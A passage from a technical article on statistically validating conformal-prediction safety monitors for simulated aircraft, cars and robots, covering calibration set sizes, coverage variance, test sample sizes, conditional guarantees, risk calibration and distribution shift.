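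With 200 runs, 45 percent of calibration sets produce a monitor whose coverage is below the advertised 95 percent, which does not contradict the theorem. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, call this a bad calibration event. In their example, with 30 calibration runs and a 90 percent target, coverage has a 15 percent chance of falling below 85 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest roughly 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which at δ = 0.05 keeps coverage within about 1.5 percentage points of its target.

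The test set adds variation too. If the true coverage is p, the number of successes in J held-out runs is binomial. The proof in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows that averaging this binomial over the beta distribution of p gives a beta-binomial distribution. For a test of 100 runs, the standard deviation of the observed coverage is 2.7 percentage points with 200 calibration runs, and the calibration set accounts for a third of the variance. With 5,680 calibration runs, the standard deviation is 2.2 points, and almost all the variance comes from the test set. The lowest result in the driving study was 92 out of 100. This is not alarming, because a monitor that meets every premise of the theorem would score 92 or lower in about one in six such experiments.

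### Two ways to repeat the experiment

In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues describe two procedures for checking coverage by repetition. One checks the marginal guarantee:

1. Draw K new calibration runs and one new test run.
2. Compute C from the calibration runs, and record whether the test run's score is at most C.
3. Repeat this N times. The share of successes is the empirical coverage, which approaches 1 − δ as N grows.

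The other checks the spread between calibration sets:

1. Draw K new calibration runs and J new test runs.
2. Compute C, and record the share of the J scores that are at most C.
3. Repeat this N times, and compare the histogram of the N shares with the beta curve.

Their example is a simulated robot that has to reach two sites, which it locates with noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two location errors, and δ is 0.05. With N = 500, the empirical coverage was 0.963 for K = 100, 0.947 for K = 500 and 0.957 for K = 1,000. The standard error of a share of 500 is about one percentage point, so all three figures fit a true value of 95 percent. The absence of a trend is also what the theory predicts, because a larger calibration set narrows the spread of coverage but hardly moves its average. (None of the three figures is a multiple of 1/500, so the number of checks behind them was probably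 not exactly 500.)

Lindemann and colleagues used J = 500 for their histogram, which they say approaches the beta curve as N and J grow. But J = 500 is still too small for a close match. At K = 1,000, the beta distribution has a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points, while coverage measured on 500 test runs has one of 1.19 points. The histogram would therefore look 1.7 times too wide against the beta curve, and a tester might wrongly suspect a bug. The correct comparison is with the beta-binomial distribution for the actual J.

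The marginal check is wasteful. At K = 200, each repetition uses 201 runs to produce a single yes or no, and a standard error of one percentage point takes 473 repetitions, or about 95,000 runs. Testing each margin on 100 runs instead of one gives the same precision with seven calibration sets and 2,100 runs in total. The driving study had only 300 runs per controller left after training, too few for even this smaller check. Most people with a fast simulator could run it.

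### Asking for coverage from one calibration set

For a calibration-conditional guarantee, the designers take C from higher up the sorted list of scores. The simplest rule in the survey replaces the level 1 − δ by

$$1-\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2K}},$$

where β is the accepted probability of a bad draw. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean.

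With δ = β = 0.05, the logarithm is 2.996. The level has to stay below 1, so the square root must be smaller than 0.05, which requires K to exceed 2.996/(2 × 0.0025), or about 600 runs. Because the rule also counts one infinite score among the K + 1, the first finite margin appears at K = 639. Lindemann and colleagues give another formula that does better for small δ and needs 343 runs.

The beta law gives the exact answer. The designers want the smallest position r at which coverage below 1 − δ has a probability of at most β. Coverage falls below 95 percent when too few calibration scores lie in the top 5 percent of the distribution, so they look for the largest m with

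$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{K}{j}\delta^{\,j}(1-\delta)^{K-j}\le\beta$$

and set r = K − m. For K = 200 the sum is 2.6 percent at m = 4 and 6.2 percent at m = 5, so the margin is the 196th smallest score. The smallest workable calibration set has m = 0, where the condition becomes 0.95^K ≤ 0.05, and K = 59 is the first to satisfy it.

| Calibration runs | Position for the marginal guarantee | Exact position, β = 0.05 | Hoeffding position, β = 0.05 |
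|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 57 | 59 | none |
| 200 | 191 | 196 | none |
| 5,680 | 5,397 | 5,424 | 5,490 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more trajectories because it allows for as much variance as a fair coin toss, and an event with a probability of 5 percent has less than a fifth of that. The exact rule takes a few lines of code, so Hoeffding's formula is worth using only when someone needs an expression to manipulate on paper.

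The minimum of 59 calibration runs equals the number of clean test runs needed to rule out a failure rate above 5 percent, because both calculations use the probability that 59 independent scores all miss the top 5 percent. Calibrating on only 59 runs is hardly advisable, because the margin is then the single worst score and the average coverage is 59/60, or 98.3 percent, so the monitor clears fewer runs than it could. The exact rule is less conservative at larger K, with an average coverage of 97.5 percent at K = 200 and 95.5 percent at K = 5,680.

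### What a test of 100 runs can show

The F-16 monitor of Lindemann and colleagues succeeded on 96 of 100 test trajectories, so the exact binomial bound puts its true coverage at 91.1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. The driving monitors succeeded on 95 of 100 for the safety requirement, which gives a lower bound of 89.8 percent. Neither test is enough by itself to certify 95 percent coverage. That would have taken at least 99 successes, and a monitor whose coverage is exactly 95 percent gets that many in 3.7 percent of tests.

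A monitor whose true failure rate exactly equals its stated level fails certification at least 95 percent of the time, however many runs the test includes, because a valid 95 percent bound excludes the true failure rate in at most 5 percent of tests. Standard conformal prediction is designed to put coverage at about the stated level. Its users can realistically ask a weaker question: whether the test would have exposed a monitor that falls short of that level.

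Suppose the tester raises an alarm when the number of failures would have a probability below 5 percent at a true failure rate of p₀ = 0.05, and wants an 80 percent chance of an alarm if the true rate is p₁. The usual normal approximation gives

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^{2}.$$

For a monitor with 93 percent coverage, p₁ is 0.07. The two terms in the numerator are 0.358 and 0.215. Their sum divided by 0.02 is 28.7, and squaring that gives about 820.

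| True coverage | Test runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting that it is below 95 percent |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 150 |
| 92 percent | 380 |
| 93 percent | 820 |
| 94 percent | 3,100 |

With 100 runs, the check raises an alarm at ten failures, which a monitor with 93 percent coverage reaches in only 16 percent of tests.

The meaning of an alarm depends on the calibration set. If 820 runs showed that a driving monitor covers 93 percent, its user would have good reason to complain, but the result would be consistent with the theorem, because one calibration set in ten gives coverage of 93 percent or less at K = 200. The same result for the F-16 monitor would be strong evidence that a premise had failed or that the code was wrong.

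Smaller tests are common. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) ran 50 trials each of filters that take over from an ordinary controller when a simulated car is about to crash while overtaking. The best of five networks had one violation and a combination of all five had two. The corresponding upper bounds on the violation rate, 9.1 and 12.1 percent, are too close to rank the two filters. Tabbara and colleagues say the sample size is a likely reason why violations didn't fall steadily as they made the filters more cautious.

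A stricter standard requires the upper confidence bound, not just the observed rate, to lie below the stated level. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) reports its results this way. In its simulations, a robot drives through a maze while a safety filter corrects its steering, and a statistical test determines how small a margin for model error the filter may use. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of exceeding the margin never rises above 30 percent during a run. The authors simulated 200 runs in each of five settings, with δ between 0.025 and 0.2. No run broke the limit, even though they counted a run as a failure if their estimate of the risk was too imprecise to tell. This gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.5 percent, on the failure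 rate, which is below δ in every setting. Two older methods, which control only a long-run average, broke the limit in 99.5 and 65.5 percent of runs, so the simulations were clearly able to reveal failures.

Trakas and colleagues could meet this standard because their method's true failure rate was far below δ. Designers of a conformal monitor can use the exact rule above to aim for a failure rate below δ as well. If they set the margin at the 196th of 200 scores and the true coverage is 97 percent, a test of 630 runs has about an 80 percent chance of certifying 95 percent coverage. The test certifies that level if there are 22 or fewer failures.

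### Dependent runs and reused runs

All these numbers count independent runs, and a dataset often holds fewer of those than its size suggests. Time steps are the most common case. Suppose a tester records 100 flights of 200 steps each and checks the forecast at every step. If outcomes at two steps of the same flight have a correlation of 0.5, the 20,000 checks carry as much information about the average failure rate as

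$$\frac{20{,}000}{1+199\times 0.5}\approx 199$$

independent ones.

Ramos and colleagues point out that dependence within the calibration set distorts the beta law. Suppose designers cut 20 flights into ten excerpts each and treat the result as K = 200. In the extreme case where all excerpts from a flight have the same score, the 191st smallest score is the worst flight's score, and coverage on a new flight follows Beta(20, 1). Average coverage is 95.2 percent, so a marginal check would not detect the problem. But coverage falls below 90 percent for 12 percent of calibration sets, compared with 0.35 percent of sets of 200 independent runs.

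The easy remedy is to take one score from each trajectory. Tabbara and colleagues draw one state at random from each trajectory for their calibration set. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) calibrate a drone warning system on the state at which a human observer stopped each flight that looked unsafe. Because each unsafe flight contributes one state, the guaranteed miss rate applies to whole flights.

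Other tests work even when steps are dependent. Trakas and colleagues use an e-value, a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis. In their illustration, the hypothesis is that at every step, given everything that happened before, a robot has at least a 10 percent chance of ending up closer to an obstacle than predicted. The score starts at 1. Each step without such an event multiplies it by 1.05, and each event multiplies it by 0.55. If the hypothesis is true, the score can't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. It reaches 20 after 62 steps without an event. A binomial test needs only 29 trials without an event, but they must be independent, and the e-value test also lets the tester stop at any time. Its conclusion is narrower, though, since rejecting the hypothesis shows only that the risk was below 10 percent at some step so far.

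Random resplits of one dataset resemble the repeated experiment but provide much less information. When new data is unavailable, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend shuffling the scores, dividing them into a calibration and a test part, computing the coverage, and repeating this at least 100 times. If 300 different scores are split at random into 200 for calibration and 100 for testing, a given test score is equally likely to have any rank among itself and the 200 calibration scores, so the coverage averaged over all splits is exactly 191/201, or 95.02 percent. The average would be the same for 300 numbers from a random-number generator or 300 excerpts from three flights. Angelopoulos and Bates present the procedure as a check that the code is correct, and it works well for that, but an average of 95 percent over 500 resplits is not evidence about the system.

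Tuning on the held-out set, by contrast, makes a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a monitor, each with a true coverage of 93 percent, tries them all on the same 100 runs and reports the best. If the versions failed on unrelated runs, there would be a 79 percent chance that at least one scored 97 percent or more. Similar versions tend to fail on the same runs, which lowers that chance. If the team fixes the 20 versions in advance, it can correct for the selection by dividing the 5 percent error probability by 20. It then needs 117 clean runs instead of 59 to rule out a failure rate above 5 percent. If the team designs each version in response to the failures of the one before, no such simple count exists, and it needs fresh runs for the final test.

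Choosing the guarantee after seeing the failures is a related mistake, although it can be harmless. After k failures in N runs, Tabbara and colleagues set the conformal level from k and conclude that the probability of a safe run follows Beta(N − k, k + 1). The conformal theorem doesn't apply to a level chosen this way. But the 5 percent quantile of that distribution is exactly the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, so a user who uses only that quantile still gets a valid guarantee.

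Reusing trajectories is also legitimate when a theorem accounts for it. Feldman and colleagues set their warning threshold from the same unsafe flights that define the warning region, by comparing each flight with all the others. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trajectories to learn and calibrate a monitor that decides when to stop an AI coding agent. Its guarantee requires past and future runs to be exchangeable within each class (those that need intervention and those that don't), and the learned monitor to change little when one trajectory is swapped for another. These conditions replace the separate calibration set, and a user has to be able to defend them.

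### What a report should state

Most of the uncertainty about sample size would disappear if authors published a few figures: the number of independent runs in the calibration and test sets, the position in the sorted list from which the margin came, and the number of failures. Percentages alone aren't enough. For example, the abstract of Chen and colleagues gives a false-positive rate of 13.64 percent, which could be 3 runs in 22, with an upper bound of about 32 percent, or 12 in 88, with an upper bound of about 21 percent. Authors should also say how many versions of the monitor they tried on the held-out runs, and whether repeated trials used new data or resplits.

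The design of a coverage check depends on the claim being tested. A test of the marginal theorem needs fresh calibration sets, each with its own test runs, so that the results can be compared with the beta-binomial distribution. To support the claim for a single monitor that someone intends to use, the check needs one calibration set, a margin from the exact rule, and several hundred new runs that give an upper bound on the failure rate below δ.

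## Whether the guarantee holds for the runs a monitor clears

Confirming that a monitor has 95 percent coverage does not show how often it is right when it clears a run. Operators care most about this rate, because a cleared flight continues without the second look that a flagged one gets.

Lindemann and colleagues tested their F-16 monitor on 100 flights, and the statement "if cleared, then satisfied" held for all of them. The statement holds automatically for any flight the monitor doesn't clear, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing how many flights it cleared. Their paper plots predicted against true robustness for the 100 flights but doesn't give that number.

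### How a useless monitor can score 100 out of 100

Suppose 97 of every 100 flights satisfy the specification anyway. The table compares four monitors on them.

| Monitor | Missed violations | "If cleared, then satisfied" is true | Violations among cleared runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears nothing | 0 | 100 of 100 | none to count |
| Clears 20 runs at random | 0.6 on average | 99.4 of 100 | 3 percent |
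| Clears everything | 3 | 97 of 100 | 3 percent |
| Clears 20 runs, including all 3 that violate | 3 | 97 of 100 | 15 percent |

All four exceed 95 percent. Three of them ignore the flight entirely, and the monitor in the last row does worse than random choice.

A correctly calibrated conformal monitor can end up in that last row. In an invented example, the network forecasts the lowest point of each of 100 flights. For 80 flights it forecasts 10 metres below the floor, but the actual lowest point is 30 metres above it. For 17 flights it correctly forecasts 40 metres above the floor. For the remaining 3 it also forecasts 40 metres above, but the aircraft drops to 20 metres below. The forecast errors (forecast minus actual) are therefore −40, 0 and 60 metres. Because 97 percent of the errors are 0 or less, a large calibration set with δ = 0.05 gives a margin C of 0. The monitor then clears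 the 20 flights with a forecast of 40 metres, and 3 of them (15 percent) violate the specification, even though coverage is 97 percent, above the 95 percent that the theorem guarantees.

### What coverage does bound

Write ρ̂ for the predicted robustness of a run and ρ for the true one. Because a missed violation can occur only when the forecast error ρ̂ − ρ exceeds C,

$$P(\text{cleared and violating})\;\le\;P(\hat\rho-\rho>C)\;\le\;\delta .$$

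Dividing by the share of runs that the monitor clears turns this bound on all runs into the one that an operator would want:

$$P(\text{violating}\mid\text{cleared})\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{P(\text{cleared})}.$$

The guarantee is weaker for monitors that clear fewer runs, even though they look more cautious. With δ = 0.05 and 100 runs, up to 5 of the cleared runs may violate the specification. That is 25 percent of the cleared runs if the monitor clears 20, and 6.25 percent if it clears 80. If it clears 5 or fewer, all of them may be violations.

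To bring violations among cleared runs down to 5 percent when the monitor clears a fifth of them, the designers would have to set δ to 0.01. But a smaller δ widens the margin, so the monitor clears fewer runs and the bound rises again. Testing the cleared runs directly is easier. If the test runs are independent, the cleared ones are independent draws from the population of runs that this monitor clears, so the exact binomial bound applies to them alone. If the F-16 monitor cleared all 100 test flights, the absence of violations would limit the violation rate among cleared flights to at most 3.0 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If it cleared 20, the bound would be 13.9 percent. Ruling out a rate above 5 percent takes 59 cleared flights without a violation, so a monitor that clears one flight in five needs about 295 test flights.

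### Two wordings of the theorem

In their 2023 theorem, Lindemann and colleagues state that a run satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − δ *if* its predicted robustness exceeds C. Only 85 percent of the cleared flights in the invented example are safe, so the theorem cannot mean that 95 percent of cleared flights are safe, which is how most readers would take it.

According to a footnote in the paper, its probabilities are unconditional. But the unconditional probability of satisfaction is the share of all runs that satisfy the specification, which doesn't depend on whether the monitor has cleared the current run. In the paper's example of a random process, that share is 0.5, and clearing one run can't raise it to 0.95. So the sentence is wrong under this reading too.

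The slip is in the last step of the proof. The earlier steps correctly show that ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C with probability at least 1 − δ. The last step then treats ρ̂ as a fixed number, although it varies from run to run together with ρ. In their later survey, Lindemann and colleagues state the theorem with the whole inequality inside the probability:

$$P\big(\rho\ge\hat\rho-C\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The complete statement "if cleared, then satisfied" is therefore true with probability at least 1 − δ. This wording is correct and matches what the researchers counted in their tests. The survey's problem statement still uses the older wording, which calls a positive lower bound on robustness sufficient for satisfaction with probability 1 − δ. An engineer who copied that sentence into a safety case would claim more than anyone has proved.

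### Calibrating the decision to accept

Designers can also calibrate the decision to accept, by setting the threshold from the number of wrong acceptances in the calibration set. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, compared this approach with calibration for coverage, using temporal logic formulas rather than trajectories. A language model translates an instruction into a formula, and a filter accepts or withholds it. Accepting a wrong formula corresponds to missing a violation. In one example, two objects had to overlap for 10 time units, but the formula required the overlap to start 20 time units late.

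The filter scores each formula by how suspicious it looks. Half of the score comes from translating the formula back into English and having another model rate how well the result matches the instruction. The other half measures how much five repeated translations disagree. The filter accepts a formula if its score is at or below a threshold, and the two approaches differ only in how they set that threshold.

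Calibration for coverage applies the usual conformal quantile to the scores. Calibration for risk picks the highest threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{wrong formulas accepted in calibration}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha ,$$

where n is the number of calibration examples and α is the permitted probability that a formula is both accepted and wrong. With n = 200 and α = 0.05, the threshold may let through at most 9 wrong formulas.

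The proof is another rank argument. It pools the 200 calibration examples with the new one and treats each of the 201 in turn as the new one. A wrong formula gets through only if at most 9 of the other wrong formulas have scores as low as its own, so it must be among the ten lowest-scoring wrong formulas. At most ten of the 201 examples can meet this condition. The new example is equally likely to be any of the 201, so the probability that its formula is wrong and gets through is at most 10/201, just under 5 percent.

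Wang and colleagues used three specification languages: STL, linear temporal logic (LTL), which has no time bounds, and SpaTiaL, a language for spatial relations between objects. For each language, they sorted the instructions into three levels by formula complexity, which gave nine settings. In each setting, they randomly split the data 100 times into 200 calibration and 150 test examples. The table gives the average number of wrong formulas that got through in five of the settings at α = 0.05, which permits 7.5 per 150 test examples.

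| Setting | Wrong formulas per 150 without a filter | Accepted after calibration for coverage | Accepted after calibration for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL, simplest formulas | 97 | 91 | 0 (nothing accepted) |
| LTL, most complex | 75 | 52 | 7.2 |
| STL, most complex | 83 | 73 | 1.8 |
| SpaTiaL, middle level | 22 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| SpaTiaL, simplest | 5.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

Across all nine settings, the filter calibrated for coverage passed up to 91 wrong formulas per 150, and the filter calibrated for risk passed at most 7.3. These maxima come from different settings. The risk filter withheld every formula in the setting where the coverage filter passed 91. The coverage filter passed 7.8 wrong formulas in the setting where the risk filter passed 7.3. The gap was large for the weak translator, GPT-5.2 with twenty examples in its prompt, and small for a model fine-tuned on SpaTiaL.

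When the filter targets coverage, lowering α to be safer can let through more errors, because the filter has to accept more formulas to reach the higher coverage. For the most complex STL formulas, the probability of accepting a wrong one was 18 percent at α = 0.30 and 49 percent at α = 0.05.

These results don't carry over directly to the F-16 monitor. Its score is the error in the predicted robustness, and the sign theorem links robustness to satisfaction, so its coverage limits missed violations. The suspicion score of a translated formula isn't linked to correctness in this way. But many monitors use anomaly scores with the same weakness.

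Calibration for risk, like coverage, bounds errors as a share of all inputs rather than of accepted inputs. For the most complex SpaTiaL formulas and α = 0.10, the filter accepted about 77 percent of inputs, and 8.8 percent of all inputs were both accepted and wrong. About 11 percent of the accepted formulas were therefore wrong. This is more than the 10 percent limit a casual reader would expect, but far below the 31 percent that were wrong without a filter.

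The method is also useful only if the permitted risk is lower than the error rate without a filter. For the simplest SpaTiaL formulas, 3.7 percent of translations were wrong before filtering, and at α = 0.05 the filter let nearly all of them through. If designers calibrated a flight monitor in this way with δ = 0.05, and only 3 percent of flights violated the specification, the monitor would usually clear every flight.

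Below a certain level of risk, the filter cannot accept any formula. Wang and colleagues tried using only the disagreement between repeated translations as the score. That score takes few distinct values, and 161 wrong translations among 600 STL calibration examples tied for the best one. The filter could not accept any formula without accepting all 161, so the smallest risk it could certify was 162/601, or 27 percent.

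The share of inputs accepted at a fixed risk is a good measure of how informative the score is. For the STL translator, with an error rate of 48 percent and α = 0.10, a perfect score would let the filter accept 62 percent of inputs (the 52 percent that are right and 10 percent that are wrong). An uninformative score would let it accept about 21 percent, because a random 21 percent of inputs contains the permitted number of errors. The combined score let it accept 35 percent. Readers could judge a flight monitor the same way if its designers reported the share of flights it clears.

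### False alarms and missed violations

Designers often have many normal runs and few failures, so they calibrate on the normal runs alone. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms but not missed violations, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A neural network learns from 83 normal runs to predict the next camera and joint-sensor readings, and its uncertainty is the anomaly score. Each run is judged by its highest smoothed score. The threshold is the 85 percent quantile of those scores on held-out normal runs, which should limit false alarms to 15 percent if new normal runs are exchangeable with the held-out ones.

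The researchers put seven other scores through the same calibration.

| Anomaly score | Normal runs passed | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the network | 87.9 percent | 95.1 percent |
| Similarity to known normal images | 80.7 percent | 55.2 percent |
| Error in reconstructing the image | 80.6 percent | 45.8 percent |
| Smoothness of the movement | 64.7 percent | 25.3 percent |
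| Random numbers | 55.3 percent | 25.7 percent |

All five scores came with the same nominal guarantee, but their detection rates ranged from 25 to 95 percent. This difference could be seen only by testing them on the failures in the test set. Some scores also had false alarm rates far above the permitted 15 percent, which Ward and colleagues attribute to the small number of normal runs.

The detection figures are based on 9 failures, and the percentages are averages over 32 random splits of the normal runs. Even if the monitor had caught all 9 failures in every split, the exact binomial bound would only support a detection rate of at least 72 percent. The ranking of the best and worst scores is probably right, but 9 failures are far too few to justify a figure as precise as 95.1 percent.

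To guarantee detection, designers have to calibrate the monitor on failures. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) does this for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A neural network trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings estimates the aircraft's position and heading. Its estimates can become badly wrong in rain, snow or darkness. A fault occurs when the estimated position is off by more than 1.3 metres or the estimated heading by more than 7 degrees. When the monitor raises an alarm, the aircraft brakes to a stop.

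From each calibration run with a fault, the researchers take only the anomaly score at the moment the first fault occurs, so that the scores are independent. Suppose there are 20 of these scores, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current score exceeds the lowest. If a new run has a fault, its score at the first fault is equally likely to take any rank among the 21. It is the lowest with probability 1/21, or 4.8 percent, and the monitor can miss the fault only in that case. An alarm before the fault also counts as a detection.

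With A as the set of recorded fault scores, the general bound is

$$P(\text{no alarm by the first fault}\mid\text{fault})\;\le\;\delta+\frac{1}{|A|+1},$$

plus a term for differences between calibration and deployment. A total bound of 5 percent requires at least 20 recorded faults, however many normal runs there are. If 3 percent of runs contain a fault, collecting 20 takes about 670 runs, and if one run in 10,000 does, it takes 200,000. Engineers can provoke faults instead, for instance by simulating heavy rain, but the bound then applies to faults of the kind they provoked.

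Sinha and colleagues calibrated their monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The miss rate stayed below the bound at every setting of δ, and the monitor raised almost no false alarms even with a total bound of 5 percent. More than 80 percent of the runs in which it stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in failure. These results are stronger evidence than an if-then score because they include the rates of both misses and false alarms.

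A bound on the share of violating runs that the monitor clears also gives a much tighter bound on the share of cleared runs that are violations. If 3 percent of runs violate the specification and the monitor clears at most 5 percent of those, then at most 0.15 percent of all runs are both cleared and violating. If the monitor clears a fifth of all runs, at most 0.75 percent of cleared runs are violations, compared with 25 percent under the coverage guarantee alone. This tighter bound requires collecting violating runs and knowing the violation rate.

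### Averages that hide weak groups

Coverage can also be much worse in some situations than in others. Suppose 90 percent of flights take place in calm air, where forecasts are too optimistic by at most 10 metres, and 10 percent in turbulence, where half of the forecasts are too optimistic by more than 30 metres. The 95 percent margin is then 30 metres, which covers every calm flight but only half of the turbulent ones. This margin is also wider than necessary in calm air, where the monitor won't clear a flight forecast to stay 20 metres above the floor.

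*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for systems that can continue in several distinct ways, called modes. For example, a car at a crossroads may turn left, turn right or go straight. The monitor uses a generative neural network to simulate many possible continuations from the current state and sorts them by mode. For each mode, it takes an interval that contains the middle 90 percent of the simulated robustness values, then adjusts it with a conformal margin from calibration runs of that mode only. The 90 percent coverage guarantee therefore holds for each mode separately.

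| Task | Width of a single interval for all modes | Total width with an interval per mode | Coverage in each mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.2 | 10.8 | 90.5, 90.4, 89.9 percent |
| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.4 | 7.4 | 99.7, 95.3, 96.0 percent |
| Crossroads, distance from another car | 10.0 | 11.9 | 93.9, 86.6, 89.4 percent |
| Crossroads with a pedestrian | 15.0 | 8.5 | 97.3, 92.6, 95.6 percent |
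| Navigation around obstacles | 1.1 | infinite | 86.2, 90.1, 90.3, 88.0 percent |

Separate intervals roughly halved the total width in three of the five tasks. In the first task, the single interval ran from −15 to 5, so the monitor couldn't clear anything, but the separate intervals showed which level was safe. This helps mainly when the system can choose its mode. If the direction of the car's turn isn't known in advance, the monitor still has to allow for the worst mode.

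Cairoli and colleagues write that coverage always meets the 90 percent target, but some of their figures fall below it. With 200 starting states in each test, shortfalls of this size could be due to chance. But in the navigation task, the two lowest figures, 86.2 and 88.0 percent, are for the two modes that the robot rarely enters, where one would expect lower coverage. The paper doesn't give the single interval's coverage within each mode, so it is unclear how far its coverage in some modes falls below its average.

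When the researchers sorted the runs with a learned classifier instead of the true modes, coverage in the two rare modes rose to 100 percent because the intervals there were infinitely wide, as the last row shows. Such intervals are as useless as a monitor that clears nothing. To get finite intervals, each mode needs at least 9 calibration runs of its own for 90 percent coverage and 19 for 95 percent. If a mode occurs in 1 percent of runs, collecting 19 takes about 1,900 runs. With a learned classifier, the guarantee also applies to the modes as the classifier assigns them, and a misclassified run may belong to a mode with much poorer coverage.

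Coverage of 95 percent in every individual situation, such as after each possible record of the first two seconds of a flight, would be better still. No method can guarantee this from data alone while keeping its margins finite, because exactly the same record practically never occurs twice, so the calibration set contains no other flight with it. For any record x, there could be a second system that behaves differently only after records extremely close to x, where its forecast errors exceed a million metres. Calibration data from the two systems would almost certainly look the same. A method with guaranteed coverage at x for both systems must therefore return a margin above a million metres at least 95 percent of the time, even for the original system. The same argument works for any number in place of a million, so the margin must be infinite in at least 95 percent of cases.

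This result does not rule out guarantees for a few groups chosen in advance, because each group contains many runs. Other remedies adapt the margin to the situation without guaranteeing coverage there. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) describes two common ones. The first divides each forecast error by an estimate of how difficult the situation is. If that estimate is 5 metres in calm air and 25 in turbulence, and calibration gives a margin of 1.8, the actual margins are 9 and 45 metres. Sun cautions that such estimates can be unstable and are not directly related to the quantile that the designers want. The second, conformalised quantile regression, trains the network to predict an upper and a lower quantile for each situation, then corrects both by one calibrated amount. Cairoli and colleagues use a variant of it within each mode. Both remedies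 keep the average guarantee, and with a good estimate of difficulty they come closer to equal coverage, but finding out how close requires a test within each group.

### The counts a report should give

Four counts are enough to answer most of these questions: cleared runs that satisfied the specification, cleared runs that violated it, and the same two counts for flagged runs. Runs on which the monitor gave no verdict need a separate pair of counts. If the designers know that the system has distinct modes or operating conditions, they should report the counts for each.

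Suppose a monitor is tested on 1,000 held-out runs. It clears 600, of which 595 satisfied the specification and 5 violated it, and flags 400, of which 370 satisfied it and 30 violated it. The if-then statement is true for 99.5 percent of the runs. The table lists other results from these counts, with one-sided 95 percent upper bounds.

| Question | Count to report | Example | Upper bound on the true rate |
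|---|---|---|---|
| How often is a run both cleared and violating? | Missed violations out of all runs | 5 of 1,000 | 1.0 percent |
| How often does a cleared run violate the specification? | Missed violations out of cleared runs | 5 of 600 | 1.7 percent |
| How often does the monitor clear a violating run? | Missed violations out of violating runs | 5 of 35 | 28 percent |
| How often does the monitor flag a satisfying run? | False alarms out of satisfying runs | 370 of 965 | 41 percent |

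## Whether held-out trajectories resemble deployment

A monitor can do well in all of these respects in testing and still fail in service. In the F-16, driving and taxiing studies, the held-out runs came from the same simulator as the calibration runs. The two sets are therefore exchangeable by construction, and the rank argument holds between them even if the simulator imitates the real machine badly. An operator needs the calibration runs to be exchangeable with future runs of the real machine, and more simulated test runs provide no evidence of that.

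Suppose that in the simulator, the errors of an altitude forecast follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 metres. With δ = 0.05 and a large calibration set, the margin C is about 16.4 metres, and about 95 of 100 held-out flights stay within it. But the real aircraft's elevators respond slightly more slowly than the simulated ones, so every real flight dips 6 metres lower and the forecasts overestimate altitude by 6 metres on average. Coverage in service is then 85 percent and the failure rate is three times the theorem's 5 percent bound, but coverage in the simulator would still be about 95 percent even after ten thousand more flights.

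### How the mismatch arises

Besides simulator error, a change in environment can make deployment differ from the held-out trajectories, sometimes immediately. Sinha and colleagues trained the camera network of their taxiing aircraft on clear mornings, then simulated 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The network's estimates got worse as soon as the rain started, and without a fallback the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. Machines also wear over time. Brakes fade and lenses get scratched, so a machine that matched its calibration data when new may no longer match it after two years.

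The monitor can also change the behaviour it was meant to predict. Suppose designers calibrate a monitor on flights made without it, then connect it to an autopilot that climbs after every alarm. The flights now contain manoeuvres missing from the calibration set. Trakas and colleagues describe a tighter feedback loop in their maze robot. The safety filter's margin for model error affects the steering, which determines where the robot goes, and the size of the model's errors depends on where the robot is. If designers measure those errors while the robot drives cautiously and then reduce the margin, the robot will drive closer to obstacles, where the old measurements may not apply.

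### How much coverage a mismatch can cost

The simplest bound uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. "The score is at most C" is one such event, so its probability can't differ between calibration and deployment by more than the distance TV between the two score distributions:

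$$P_{\text{deployment}}(\text{score}\le C)\;\ge\;1-\delta-\mathrm{TV}.$$

At a distance of 0.10, a guarantee of 0.95 falls to 0.85 in the worst case, where all the probability that moves goes from runs within the margin to runs beyond it. In the elevator example, the distance is about 0.24, so the bound guarantees only 71 percent coverage, although actual coverage is 85 percent.

A difference between held-out and deployment trajectories matters only if it changes the distribution of scores. If the real runway is a different colour from the simulated one, every real image can be told apart from the simulated ones and the distance between the distributions of recordings is 1, but the forecast errors may have the same distribution. Scores are computed from trajectories, so by the data processing inequality, their distributions are never further apart than those of the trajectories.

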